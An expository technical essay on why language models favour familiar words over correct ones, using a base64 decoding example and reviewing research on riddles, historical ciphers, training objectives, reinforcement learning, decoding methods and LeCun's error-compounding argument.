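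In 2026, some leading models still fell back on familiar answers when they responded without extended thinking. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 30 riddles with an altered version that needs no trick. In one original, a horse tied to a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can walk to it.

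Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. For 100 adults, the pattern was reversed, with 50.5% and 80.5%. In about nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
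| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |

To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, as a strong prior for the familiar answer would produce. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and only Claude did badly on the altered ones. A model can therefore have memorized the originals well and still solve the altered versions.

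The prompt specified one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what longer reasoning would have changed. Jang and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it would have helped every model.

### Solving historical ciphers

Knowing what text is likely helps when nobody has the key. A base64 string has one correct decoding that anyone can calculate, but a secret letter whose codebook is lost could mean many things, depending on what each symbol stands for. A codebreaker has to look for the meanings for the symbols that produce sensible language, which a language model is good at recognising.

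In 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve several such ciphers. The best-known is an 1809 letter in which Napoleon sent military information to Auguste de Marmont, one of his generals. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, two jobs that usually need different specialists.

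The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026) explains the method. The letter has about 1,300 coded units and uses 155 different symbols, 33 of which researchers had already identified. Some symbols stand for letters and others for whole French words. GPT-6 Astra tried many assignments using simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. It compared the results with letter and word patterns in French texts, including works by Alexandre Dumas, Victor Hugo and Marmont himself.

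Relying on such texts is risky because a model that knows the history might write a plausible letter instead of deciphering the real one. To test for this, Church reran the analysis without the reference texts connected with Napoleon and Marmont. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports a second case, in which a developer known as Prinz used GPT-6 Astra to decode a German radio message with a historical keyword, then found outside support for the result by matching the message's contents to naval records from 1918.

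Codebreakers quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) call AI's success a "turning point", though some regret that long-unsolved puzzles have become so easy. The solutions show that current models can handle ciphers far more complicated than rot-13, but not whether a model will preserve one unlikely word in a message. The symbols in the 1809 letter occur about eight times each on average, so a wrong guess for a common symbol would spoil the text in many places. If a symbol occurs only once, almost any word that fits the sentence would look right, and a historian would need another document to confirm it.

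## Repair by training

Training can change a model's predictions, whereas writing out the steps gives it easier predictions to make. In the running example, after reading b24gbXkgb3ds and writing "on my", the model gives "own" a probability of 62% and "owl" 38%. To reverse those probabilities, a developer needs to know why training produced them.

### What the loss rewards

Let p be the true distribution of the next token in some context and q the distribution that the model predicts. The average penalty, or loss, is:

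L = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence, D(p‖q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the true conditional probabilities give the lowest possible loss.

If the training data contain only correct decodings, the entropy after "on my" is 0 for this string. The training objective therefore does not require the error, since the loss reaches 0 only when the model gives "owl" a probability of 1. At 38%, the loss is just under 1 nat, the unit used with natural logarithms.

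Removing the error lowers the training loss only slightly, though, because so few messages end in "owl". The penalties on that word add only about 0.0001 nats to the average loss per message, while raising the probability of an ordinary word from 50% to 51% lowers the loss by 0.02 nats each time the word comes up.

Mistakes in the data matter less than one might expect. If 2% of the copies of this string on the web appeared next to "on my own", the best possible predictor would give "own" a probability of 2%, and greedy decoding would still write "owl". The wrong copies would have to outnumber the right ones to change the output of greedy decoding directly.

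The network also has to produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The lookup tables for base64 should fit in those layers, but training adjusts the weights in small steps and may not find them.

### Changing the prior or improving the reading

A developer can make "owl" matter more by adding examples of it or by multiplying the penalty on it. If a(w) is the weight on word w, and p(w) is its probability given what the model managed to read, the loss is lowest at:

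q(w) = a(w) p(w) / Σ a(v) p(v)

A weight of 10,000 on "owl" has the same effect as making the two words equally common. Reweighting compensates for poor reading but doesn't improve it. If the model reads the string perfectly, p is 1 for one word and 0 for the other, so the weights have no effect.

The table applies this to a million ordinary messages, 100 of which end in "owl". The figures continue the invented example and assume greedy decoding, with a random choice when the two words tie:

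| "Own" to "owl" in training | Characters read correctly | Probability of "owl" after reading an s | "Owl" messages right, of 100 | Errors per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 99% | 38% | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99% | 86% | 99 | 160 |
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 99.98% | 99 or 100 | about 5,100 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 98% | 100 | about 2 |

Training on fully balanced examples fixes "owl" but causes many new errors when the model misreads the last character as something other than s or u, which happens in about 1% of messages. Such a misreading gives no evidence about which of the two words is right. A model with the ordinary prior writes "own" in these cases and is nearly always correct, while the balanced model guesses and gets about half of them wrong.

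A ratio of 1,000 to 1 avoids most of that drawback, but a developer would have to know how reliably the model reads in order to choose it, and would have to repeat the exercise for every pair of words the model might confuse. Better reading, in the last row, corrects errors on both the rare word and the common one without changing the prior.

Random strings suit this purpose because the model can't use its prior to make up for a misreading. A developer could mix them with ordinary text so that the model can still use its prior for strings it can't read clearly.

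### Unknown facts and badly learned procedures

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* links errors in generated text to a simpler problem, deciding whether a given response is valid. In this imagined test, half of the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. A language model can take the test if one accepts every response to which it gives a probability above a threshold, 1/|E|, where |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The paper proves that:

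error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted responses and their true share. If there are many possible errors and δ is small, a model that misclassifies 5% of the test items must generate errors at least about 10% of the time.

The proof considers two kinds of misclassification. If the test accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the test rejects a valid response, the model gives that response very little probability. When δ is small, the rejected responses still have about the right total probability, so the errors among them must have the probability that the valid ones lack. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities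 of the accepted responses up or down.

A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays are facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Base64 decoding is a procedure with a fixed rule, so examples of other strings can teach the model to decode a new one.

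The paper's example of a procedure is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly found one. The paper calls V3's mistake a "poor model" error, a category that covers both models that can't represent the right rule and models that could but haven't learned it well.

A constructed base64 case shows the first type. A model that ignores the last character of the string can't distinguish b24gbXkgb3ds from b24gbXkgb3du, so it must treat both the same way. If the two strings are equally common, it will be wrong on them at least half the time. No reweighting can help this model, but learning to use the last character can.

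The theorem gives a minimum error rate but doesn't predict which error a model will make. Writing "owk" for "owl" would count the same as writing "own", so the theory supports the general claim that imperfect learning causes errors but doesn't explain why the errors tend to be likely words.

The paper also attributes errors to later training and testing, which reward guesses. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a model that is 62% sure of "own" should write it. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing "own" would earn about −2.8 on average and "I don't know" would earn 0. This scoring would lead the model to admit uncertainty in some cases where it now silently substitutes a word, but it wouldn't teach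 the model to decode. It depends on accurate confidence, which reinforcement learning can damage. In a comparison that the paper reprints, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward.

Frequency seems to affect answers even when a model has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong choice. In a related example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the error rates were 3.6% for the Gemini model tested, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

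In a second test, models had to choose between two similar scientists, and they still made many errors when they could state the deciding facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often associations appear in pretraining. But their theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two candidates, which almost guarantees that the model picks the more frequent one. In base64 decoding, the same assumption would mean that the model ignores the string. The error rates are better evidence than the theorem, and they show that training had not stopped these recent models from favoring familiar answers.

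### When next-token training misses the procedure

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish errors that arise during generation from errors learned in training. Generation errors accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. A model that fails this way may still be a good next-token predictor, and a program that checks its output and retries could recover the right answer.

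Errors learned in training are more serious because the model predicts the next token badly even when everything before it is right. Writing "own" after a correct "on my" is an error of this type. Bachmann and Nagarajan identify teacher-forcing as one cause. This is the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens during training instead of the ones it would have written.

Their test uses a graph with several separate paths leading out from one start node. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small constructed case:

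| | Path |
|---|---|
| First path | 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 |
| Second path | 7 → 5 → 8 → 2 |
| Answer for start 7 and goal 2 | 7, 5, 8, 2 |

The only difficult token is the 5, because the model has to trace the path back from 2 to 8 and from 8 to 5 to choose it. But during training, the model is given the correct 5 before it predicts the 8, so it can find the 8 by looking for the link that begins with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements.

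Once the model has learned the cheat, training on the later tokens does not help it learn to trace the path. It can learn this only from the difficult token, and a partly correct method does not improve its prediction of that token. If the network had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 combinations for the right one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random, which gives 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

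Training the models to write the path backwards removed the difficulty, because each node on the way back has only one predecessor. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs.

The node labels are random numbers, so a preference for likely text can't explain these failures. Base64 decoding resembles the task in one respect, since a model can predict "own" from the words "on my" without reading the end of the string. But that shortcut fails whenever the message says "owl", while the Clever Hans cheat works on every training example. Decoding base64 also doesn't require planning backwards from the end of the answer. The experiment shows that a model can minimise most of its loss without learning the intended procedure, but it doesn't show that this happened with base64.

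*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) replies that the design of the task causes the failure and that next-token training can succeed after small changes. Three changes each worked on small graphs: hiding some of the answer tokens, training on graphs of different sizes, and asking for the path to a node partway along instead of always to the end. Frydenlund argues that each change gives the model easier versions of the problem, from which it can build up the full method.

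Written steps helped only when each step was easy to learn. When models first had to list the beginning and end of every path, only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The successful changes also stopped working as paths became longer or more numerous. The reply refutes the claim that next-token training can't learn the task at all, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to learn larger cases.

Later researchers changed the training objective, with mixed results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens perfectly solved a graph with five paths of length five, while models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), however, finds that predicting several tokens leads networks to trace the path backwards, including on graphs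 of about that size. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that learned to predict its own next internal state solved close to 100% of the graphs.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model could learn to trace internally when it had to give only the first node. They trained each model on a single path length:

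| Model | Greatest number of steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and reasoning off | 7 |

Models trained on problems with six or more steps never beat guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some problems with up to eight. So the models could carry out longer calculations than they could discover in training. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. For base64, this suggests starting with single groups of four characters and including worked steps in the training examples.

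### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen examples, such as encoded strings paired with their correct decodings. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically correct the prior. When the 99% reader reads a final s in ordinary text, the correct word is "own" 62% of the time. A model that always writes "own" in these cases therefore earns the reward 62% of the time, while one that samples each word according to its probability earns it only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Training on ordinary messages could therefore remove the random slips but make the substitution of "own" for "owl" permanent, unless it also improved the reading or led the model to write out the steps.

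GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts at b24gbXkgb3ds give "owl" and five give "own", each correct attempt scores +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, and training shifts probability towards "owl". If all eight give "own", the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them.

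Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame this obstacle. They invented a programming language for routing coloured tapes, so that no model could have seen it. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each problem, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to rewarding only complete solutions after about 100 training steps. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

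Reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not previously carry out, though the same training method failed on a harder family of puzzles. If a model decodes the base64 for "on my owl" as "on my own", it gets eight of the nine characters right, so a reward for each correct character would score the wrong answer as nearly perfect. The final stage of training therefore has to reward only exact answers.

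Sun and colleagues also tested how far such gains carry over. They trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls and measured how often its programs passed every test:

| Problems | Passed after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | near 0% |

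The model could combine what it had learned, but the gains shrank as the problems became harder and almost disappeared when the solution required a new idea.

The closest evidence for ciphers is in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on letter strings and two operations, rot-13 and moving the letters round by one place. The models had to write the result of each step. They were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations seen in training. On a new combination of the same operations, 0.01% of the complete solutions were right.

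The models could also write correct steps but give wrong answers, or the reverse. In one test with a new combination, they wrote every step correctly but got almost every answer wrong. In another, the researchers reversed the order of the two operations, which doesn't affect the result. The models gave the right answer every time but wrote the steps in the old order. A developer who checks only final answers would miss this.

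Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or removing letters to make their steps fit the familiar length. But the models learned a new combination quickly when about 15 examples of it were added per 100,000. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The strings were not words, so these experiments tested unfamiliar procedures and lengths but not the effect of how likely an answer is.

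Several studies find that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on tasks with one set of rules and tested them with another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the results for a navigation task whose directions changed from absolute to relative. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

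*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tracks such a collapse during training. The fine-tuned models followed changed instructions early on, then quickly stopped. A model fine-tuned only on standard base64 might likewise keep using the standard table after a user specifies a different one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. In path-finding, supervised training teaches a model how often nodes occur together instead of how the graph connects them, which is close to learning that "own" often follows "on my".

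The amount and source of the data explain at least part of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When both methods used the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning, and it did better than reinforcement learning when the solutions came from a mixture of two models.

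The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, which the researchers argue helped the model with new problems. For base64, this is a reason to include strings of many kinds and lengths, and to write out the steps in more than one way.

None of these experiments varied the probability of the correct answer while keeping the procedure and length the same, so they can't show whether the gains carry over to unlikely words. The best indirect evidence is that o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, still decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning strengthens the valid strategies a model already has and largely preserves its preferences among them. The theory is about strategies, but if the same is true of words, the model's preference for likely words would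 also survive training.

A developer could settle this with a base64 experiment, training a model on some pairs such as "own" and "owl" and withholding others, along with random strings, longer messages and altered base64 tables. If the model improved only on the training pairs, it would probably have learned a new prior for those words. If it also improved on the withheld pairs and the random strings, it would have learned to read base64 more accurately.

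## Repair by changing how the output is chosen

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its decoding procedure. In the running example, the model that has read b24gbXkgb3ds and written "on my" gives "own" a probability of 62% and "owl" 38%. The string favours "owl" by 6,237 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1. The most common decoding procedures can't recover "owl" from these numbers, but some others can.

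### Greedy decoding, sampling, voting and search

Suppose again that "own" and "owl" are the only candidates. The standard procedures then give these results:

| Decoding procedure | How often it writes "owl" |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | never |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 28% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 38% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 44% |
| Majority of 15 samples at temperature 1 | 18% |
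| Majority of 101 samples at temperature 1 | about 1% |
| Search for the most probable sequence | never |

A higher temperature helps "owl" a little, but with a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens it also makes every other wrong token more likely.

In majority voting, the program asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Voting makes this error more frequent, because the most common answer in a large enough sample is almost always the one the model gives the highest probability. If the model read characters with 99.9% reliability, "owl" would have a probability of 86%, and voting would cut the error rate from about one in seven for a single sample to about three in 10,000 for a majority of 15.

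Voting often helps because many errors differ from one sample to the next. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They distinguish these errors from systematic ones, which recur in every sample and which voting can't remove. If a model decoded "owl" correctly in 38% of attempts and spread its mistakes evenly over 20 different misspellings, "owl" would win a vote among 15 samples more than 90% of the time. But a strong prior makes most of the wrong samples agree on "own".

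At least one of the 15 samples is still "owl" 99.9% of the time, so a program that could recognise the right answer, for instance by encoding each candidate, would nearly always find it.

Searching for the most probable whole sequence doesn't help either. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial answers and compares the products of their token probabilities. "On my own" and "on my owl" share their first two words, so if those words have probability q, the complete phrases have probabilities 0.62q and 0.38q, and even a perfect search returns "on my own". Search helps when greedy decoding misses the most probable sequence, but here the most probable sequence is wrong.

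A longer message could change the result. If the string continued with "and her chicks", the model might assign those words a much higher probability after "owl" than after "own". If that probability were more than 1.6 times as high, a search would return "owl", while greedy decoding would already have written "own".

### Subtracting the prior

A program can measure the prior by running the model a second time without the encoded string. It can then subtract part of it from each word's score:

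score(w) = log P(w | prompt with the string) − λ × log P(w | prompt without the string)

Without the string, "own" leads by 10,000 to 1, or 9.21 in natural logarithms. With the string, it leads by only 0.47. "Owl" therefore wins once λ × 9.21 exceeds 0.47, which happens at a weight of about 0.05. Turning the scores back into probabilities gives:

| Weight λ | Remaining prior for "own" | Probability of "own" | Probability of "owl" |
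|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 6,310 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1,000 to 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 100 to 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

A weight of 0.25 has the same effect as training the model on a 1,000 to 1 mixture of the two words. Either method raises errors on ordinary messages from 100 to about 160 per million. A program can limit the subtraction to requests for an exact decoding, whereas training affects other requests too.

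The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which originally compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) gives its score as:

log P_expert(w) − log P_amateur(w)

For base64, a suitable amateur would be a model that has learned that "own" follows "on my" but can't decode the string. The difference alone could favour an absurd word because the amateur assigns it even less probability than the expert does. The method therefore considers only words that the expert assigns enough probability.

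Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which compares one model's predictions with and without part of its input:

P_new(w) ∝ P(w | with input) × [P(w | with input) / P(w | without input)]^α

In the Bayesian calculation, this raises the evidence to the power 1 + α and leaves the prior unchanged. With α = 1, the evidence for "owl" becomes 6,237², or about 38.9 million to 1, and the odds favor "owl" over "own" by about 3,890 to 1. The smallest weight that puts "owl" ahead is again about 0.05.

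One of their tests, MemoTrap, closely resembles the base64 example. The model must give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". With greedy decoding, LLaMA-13B wrote the requested ending in 23.8% of cases, and context-aware decoding raised this to 57.1%. FLAN-T5 XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, improved from 82.0% to 88.7%. Among the OPT models, the gain grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models had stronger priors for familiar sayings.

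Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the MemoTrap test on six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also varied the second prompt, which supplies the prediction to subtract:

| Second prompt | Requested ending produced |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 66.0% |
| Instruction removed | 69.1% |
| Ending requested in another example | 72.0% |
| Memorised ending requested | 72.7% |

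Replacing the requested word helped about twice as much as removing the whole instruction. For base64, this suggests keeping the instruction in the second prompt and replacing the string with one that encodes another message. But even the best method left more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so the large gains in the simple calculation may not carry over to real models.

### The cost on ordinary text

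Lee and colleagues also measured what happens when the prior is right. The models answered questions from a passage that either contradicted the fact they had probably memorised or stated it. These are average scores on two groups of tests:

| Decoding procedure | Passage contradicts the memorised fact | Passage states it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
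| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Lowering the temperature made almost no difference. Context-aware decoding helped with the contradictory passages, but on the ordinary passages it made 7.1% of the answers that were correct under sampling wrong. At twice the strength, it lowered the score on ordinary passages by 7.7 points.

Context-aware decoding raises the scores of words that the passage makes more likely. If the model already gives the right answer a high probability without the passage, that answer's score rises little, and another answer can overtake it. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the passage gave 1960 as one of the years. The model answered "1960" with ordinary sampling but "not provided" with context-aware decoding.

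To reduce this damage, Lee and colleagues used two comparisons with separate weights. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage itself. If ℓ is the log probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are the log probabilities under these two altered prompts, the score is:

ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The instruction gets the larger weight because replacing it mainly affects answers when the passage contradicts the model's memory. The method takes 3.1 times as long as sampling. Context-aware decoding needs two runs of the model, and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that it takes twice as much computation as ordinary generation.

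A stricter instruction takes almost no effort to add and gives part of the benefit of changing the decoding method. When Lee and colleagues told the models to follow the passage even against their own knowledge, the score on one test of contradictory passages rose from 56.9 to 60.3. Their decoding method raised it to 64.9 with the normal instruction and 66.8 with the strict one. Someone using a model to decode base64 could likewise ask for the exact wording and also change how the output is chosen.

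The damage is greater when the input is misleading. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions with two types of passage. The helpful passages contained the answer to questions that the model had got wrong. The distracting ones contained something similar but incorrect, such as a nearby year. The accuracies were:

| Passage | Model without passage | Model with passage | Context-aware decoding | Method of Tao and Agrawal |
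|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 66.0% |
| Helpful | 3.0% | 51.9% | 53.1% | 64.1% |

The method usually chooses between the model's predictions with and without the passage instead of combining them. If the two predictions are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage, except for the 1 to 2% of tokens that need a contrastive method.

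This safeguard would be wrong for base64. In the example, the model gives "own" a probability of 99.99% without the string. On Tao and Agrawal's measure, the predictions with and without the string differ by about 0.16 in natural logarithms or 0.22 in bits, both below their cutoff of 0.3. Under their rule, the model would ignore the string and write "own" every time. Protecting a confident guess makes sense for a fact the model has learned, but not for a message it has never seen.

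All these methods need the model's token probabilities under more than one prompt. Tao and Agrawal couldn't test theirs on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service did not provide the necessary scores. For many commercial models, only the company that runs the model can use these methods.

### Forbidding words that don't fit

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every unacceptable token to zero and chooses among the rest. The forum post *An explanation for every token* gives the example of JSON, a common data format. A program can run a JSON parser alongside the model and allow only tokens that keep the output valid JSON.

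For base64, the program could encode each candidate and compare it with the original string. The phrase "on my own" encodes to b24gbXkgb3du, which has the wrong last character, so the program forbids "own". The phrase "on my owl" matches, and the probability of "owl" rises from 38% to 100%. This would work even if the model had given "owl" a probability of one in a million.

However, the constraint allows the model only one byte at each position, because each byte of the message must match the corresponding eight bits of the string. A program that applies the constraint has therefore effectively decoded the message itself. A JSON parser doesn't determine the answer, because many different contents fit the format.

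Weaker constraints leave the model a choice but don't fix the error. Requiring the message to have nine characters allows both phrases, and so does requiring every word to be in an English dictionary. The dictionary rule would also exclude the correct answer if the message contained an unusual name.

### LeCun's argument against token-by-token generation

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that the fault lies in generating text one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, defines e as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

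P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens if the per-token error rate e is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. Better training therefore only postpones the failure, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Base64 decoding suits this argument well because a base64 string has only one correct decoding. Once the model has written "own" in its final answer, nothing it adds can make the answer correct. When writing an essay, the model can recover from an unexpected word because there are many good essays.

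Some evidence also supports the formula. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven model setups 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. A common error was to carry a 1 when a column added up to 9, or to fail to carry when it added up to 10. These mistakes were largely independent, so the chance of avoiding them all was about (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of columns that add up to 9 or 10, roughly one in five for random numbers.

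In the same experiment, the models also made errors that don't fit the formula. They sometimes shifted one number by a few places before adding, and how often they did this depended on how the tokenizer split the digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer groups digits in threes.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also argues that the chance of correct reasoning falls exponentially as the reasoning gets longer. But this result depends on an assumed error curve that the paper's measurements only suggest, so it is weaker evidence than a direct count of errors.

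### Replies to LeCun

The most common objection is that errors aren't independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that dependence can make the true success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and gets 1% of the tokens wrong, which makes 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 answers contain none. If they all fall in one answer, the other 99 are correct, but if every answer contains one error, no answer is correct.

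LeCun called the assumption a strong one in an interview recounted in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). His September 2025 slides stated it explicitly, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

But the argument doesn't really need independence. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token is wrong, e₂ the chance that the second is wrong if the first was right, and so on. The probability that every token is right is then exactly:

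(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

This product still falls to zero if the error rates stay above some fixed level, but not if they shrink quickly enough. For example, if the rate starts at 1% and halves with each token, the chance of a correct answer never falls below 98%, however long the answer is. So the more important question is how the error rate changes as the text gets longer.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it falls for most tokens, because the surrounding text makes them easier to predict. They attribute most serious errors to a small number of key tokens, which make up about 9% of ordinary text in one study they cite. Their formula has a separate error rate for each group:

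P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens. In "on my owl", the string and the prior agree on the first two words, so only the third is risky. However, concentrating the errors in a few tokens is not enough to defeat LeCun's argument. Ten key tokens with a 10% error rate give a success rate of 35%, about the same as the 37% for 1,000 tokens with a 0.1% error rate.

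The reply therefore also depends on Arbuzov and colleagues' assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This is plausible for an essay on one subject, where later sentences follow from earlier choices, but less so for a decoded message, which can introduce a new name or an unlikely word at any point. Arbuzov and colleagues also say that no one has measured all the quantities in their formula on the same test.

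The error rate can also rise with each step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which earlier mistakes stay in the context and make later ones more likely. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% per step, it reaches 1.1% by step 50. These values are illustrative, and the paper offers the model as an intuition without fitting it to data.

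Another reply is that models can correct their mistakes. Miranda proposes testing a model of errors in which the text can leave the correct path and return to it. If the text leaves with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%, the share of time it spends on the correct path settles at about 91% as the text gets longer. The writer Gwern, whom Arbuzov and colleagues cite, similarly noted in 2023 that error rates can fall when a model reasons in writing.

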